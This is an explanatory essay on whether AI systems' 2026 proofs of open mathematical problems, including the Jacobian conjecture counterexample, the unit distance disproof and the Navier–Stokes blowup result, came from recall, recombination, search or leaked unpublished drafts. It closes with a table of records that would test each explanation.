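1. No solution existed in the system's training data.
2. The system produced a correct proof.
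3. Therefore, it did more than recall a solution.

The second premise is easier to confirm, because many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first is harder to confirm, since a private solution could have reached the training data unnoticed. Even if both premises hold, they show only that the system didn't recall a solution. It could have had a new idea, combined known methods in a new way, or searched widely and used the checker to identify a proof that worked.

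djbinder's blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Luck on a few easy problems is a poor explanation for so many results, but the count doesn't show how the AI systems found any particular proof.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points close enough together always have different outputs, so the map is locally reversible. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, was that any such map over the complex numbers is reversible everywhere. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant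 non-zero slope is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The mathematician Terence Tao writes it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the variables renamed x, y and z, its three outputs are:

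- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last line is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other two lines take a minute each to check.

Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Tao points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero. The map's three outputs are polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

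The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he says that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. But checking them blindly would take too long. The counterexample has 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients no larger than 12. Even someone who knew this in advance would have about 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps to try, which would take around 10²⁴ years at a billion billion maps a second. This count does not rule out a search guided by algebra, which could be far smaller, for example if it were limited to maps with a particular symmetry.

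Mathematicians later found an explanation that makes the map less surprising. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so multiplication is not reversible globally. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials change only slightly, their roots usually move only slightly too. As long as the two polynomials share no root, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear one. Multiplication is then reversible locally, provided the scale of the polynomials is fixed.

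The remaining step is to cut the set of pairs down to a three-dimensional set that polynomial changes of variable turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of cut does this, though Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

All these ideas are old, so in hindsight the counterexample looks like a new combination of them. But people worked out this explanation afterwards. Fable may have found the map by combining these ideas or by manipulating the equations until something cancelled, and the map would be the same either way.

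### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large unit grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives about 8n unit pairs.

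The rescaled grid works because of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system, 65 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, which has the same length but a different direction. Numbers with more factors of this kind give more directions.

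Erdős's version gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved the conjecture. Its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small at ordinary sizes, since n^0.014 reaches 10 only at about 10⁷¹ points, but it keeps growing with n.

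The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries create many more unit distances. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in a plane.

This is strong evidence of recombination, and the connection was new. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas", which is fair if a connection between distant fields counts as an idea. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

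OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so there was also some search across problems. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that the result needs controls, and reports that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. This weakens the claim that the breakthrough required a more capable model, but it doesn't make the proof less of an achievement for AI. The second attempt also had an advantage, because people already knew which problem to choose and that the conjecture was false.

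### Known methods in unfamiliar places

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

Several of these proofs apply known methods far from the fields where they originated. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding the trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

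The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier proofs had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. But Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then went well beyond him, for example by suggesting a crucial length for one part of the construction. Alpöge therefore supplied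 some of the generalisation himself.

Applying a method to a problem in a distant field is a demanding form of generalisation, because nothing in the problem's usual literature points to the method. But it shows only that the system can find places where a method works. On MATH-Perturb, models often kept using a familiar method after a change to the problem had made it useless. A system with the same fault could still solve open problems, because its misapplied methods would lead to failed proofs that nobody publishes. Data on the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not solve would help show whether it has this fault, but the company has not released any, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

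### What search can explain

A reliable checker makes a low success rate useful. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. But a system that proposed steps at random would never reach one in 100. The Jacobian problem, for example, has far too many possible maps. Broad search therefore depends on proposals that are far better than chance, which the system has learned to make.

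The amount of search also varied. Most of the October results came from a single prompt and about three hours of computing per solution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to be 1 to 20 million tokens. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, described below, took about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many. Search could explain much more of that result than of a typical one from October.

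Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in the October release was similar, at 78 of 372, or 21%. This is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by sifting through candidates. That method should produce mostly counterexamples, because a single object can refute a general claim.

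This counts against the simplest version of the search explanation, but counterexamples differ greatly. The Jacobian counterexample is one formula that a student can check, while the unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements whose existence takes a long proof to establish. A system can also search for general proofs by trying many arguments and keeping the one that passes the checker.

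### Did unpublished work reach the model?

The first premise of the argument came into dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, do not always stay smooth. Whether they do is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the proof, a smooth outside force makes a fluid that starts at rest speed up without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

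Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had solved several related problems, Quanta Magazine reports. One was blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's.

Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else pursuing the route through an outside force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would find it within days. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions, and Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying, "I did not get an answer." He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

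OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the effort began on September 1 after a rumour, which the company later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents (copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages). Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof.

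The company states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had probably not helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

Two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem allow an outside force, so the prompts alone could have led agents to consider one. But the prompts don't explain why OpenAI's full Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, as Scientific American reports. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said, however, that the company's Euler proof used totally different means.

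The two proofs could be similar because they share a source. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. That published work would make the proofs alike even if neither team had influenced the other, so the similarity is weak evidence that the other team's drafts reached OpenAI's model.

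Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes itself, so even full access to their drafts would have given the model a method but not a finished proof. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it suggested that a solution was within reach, which is useful when deciding which problem to give 10,000 agents.

### Records that would settle it

Each explanation would leave different traces:

| Possible source of the proof | Records that would test it |
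|---|---|
| Unpublished work | All training data, including user data, searched for the key steps |
| Known methods, newly combined | Logs of what the agents read and when the main strategy first appeared |
| Broad search | The number of attempts, the rejected candidates and the unsolved problems |
| Human direction | Every prompt, including follow-ups written during the work |
| A new idea | A decisive step in the logs that experts cannot trace to earlier work |

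For the October release, OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the 372 problems, along with what it calls reasoning traces for the same ten. Leech and colleagues describe these traces as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning and measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing.

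The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. If the main strategy first appeared just after an agent had opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, that would be strong evidence that it came from the published work. If it appeared with no visible source, the agent might have invented it or learned it in training, and the messages alone would not be enough to tell which. OpenAI could then give the same prompts to a version of the model trained without any user data. If that version found the same strategy, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's drafts would not be needed to explain it.
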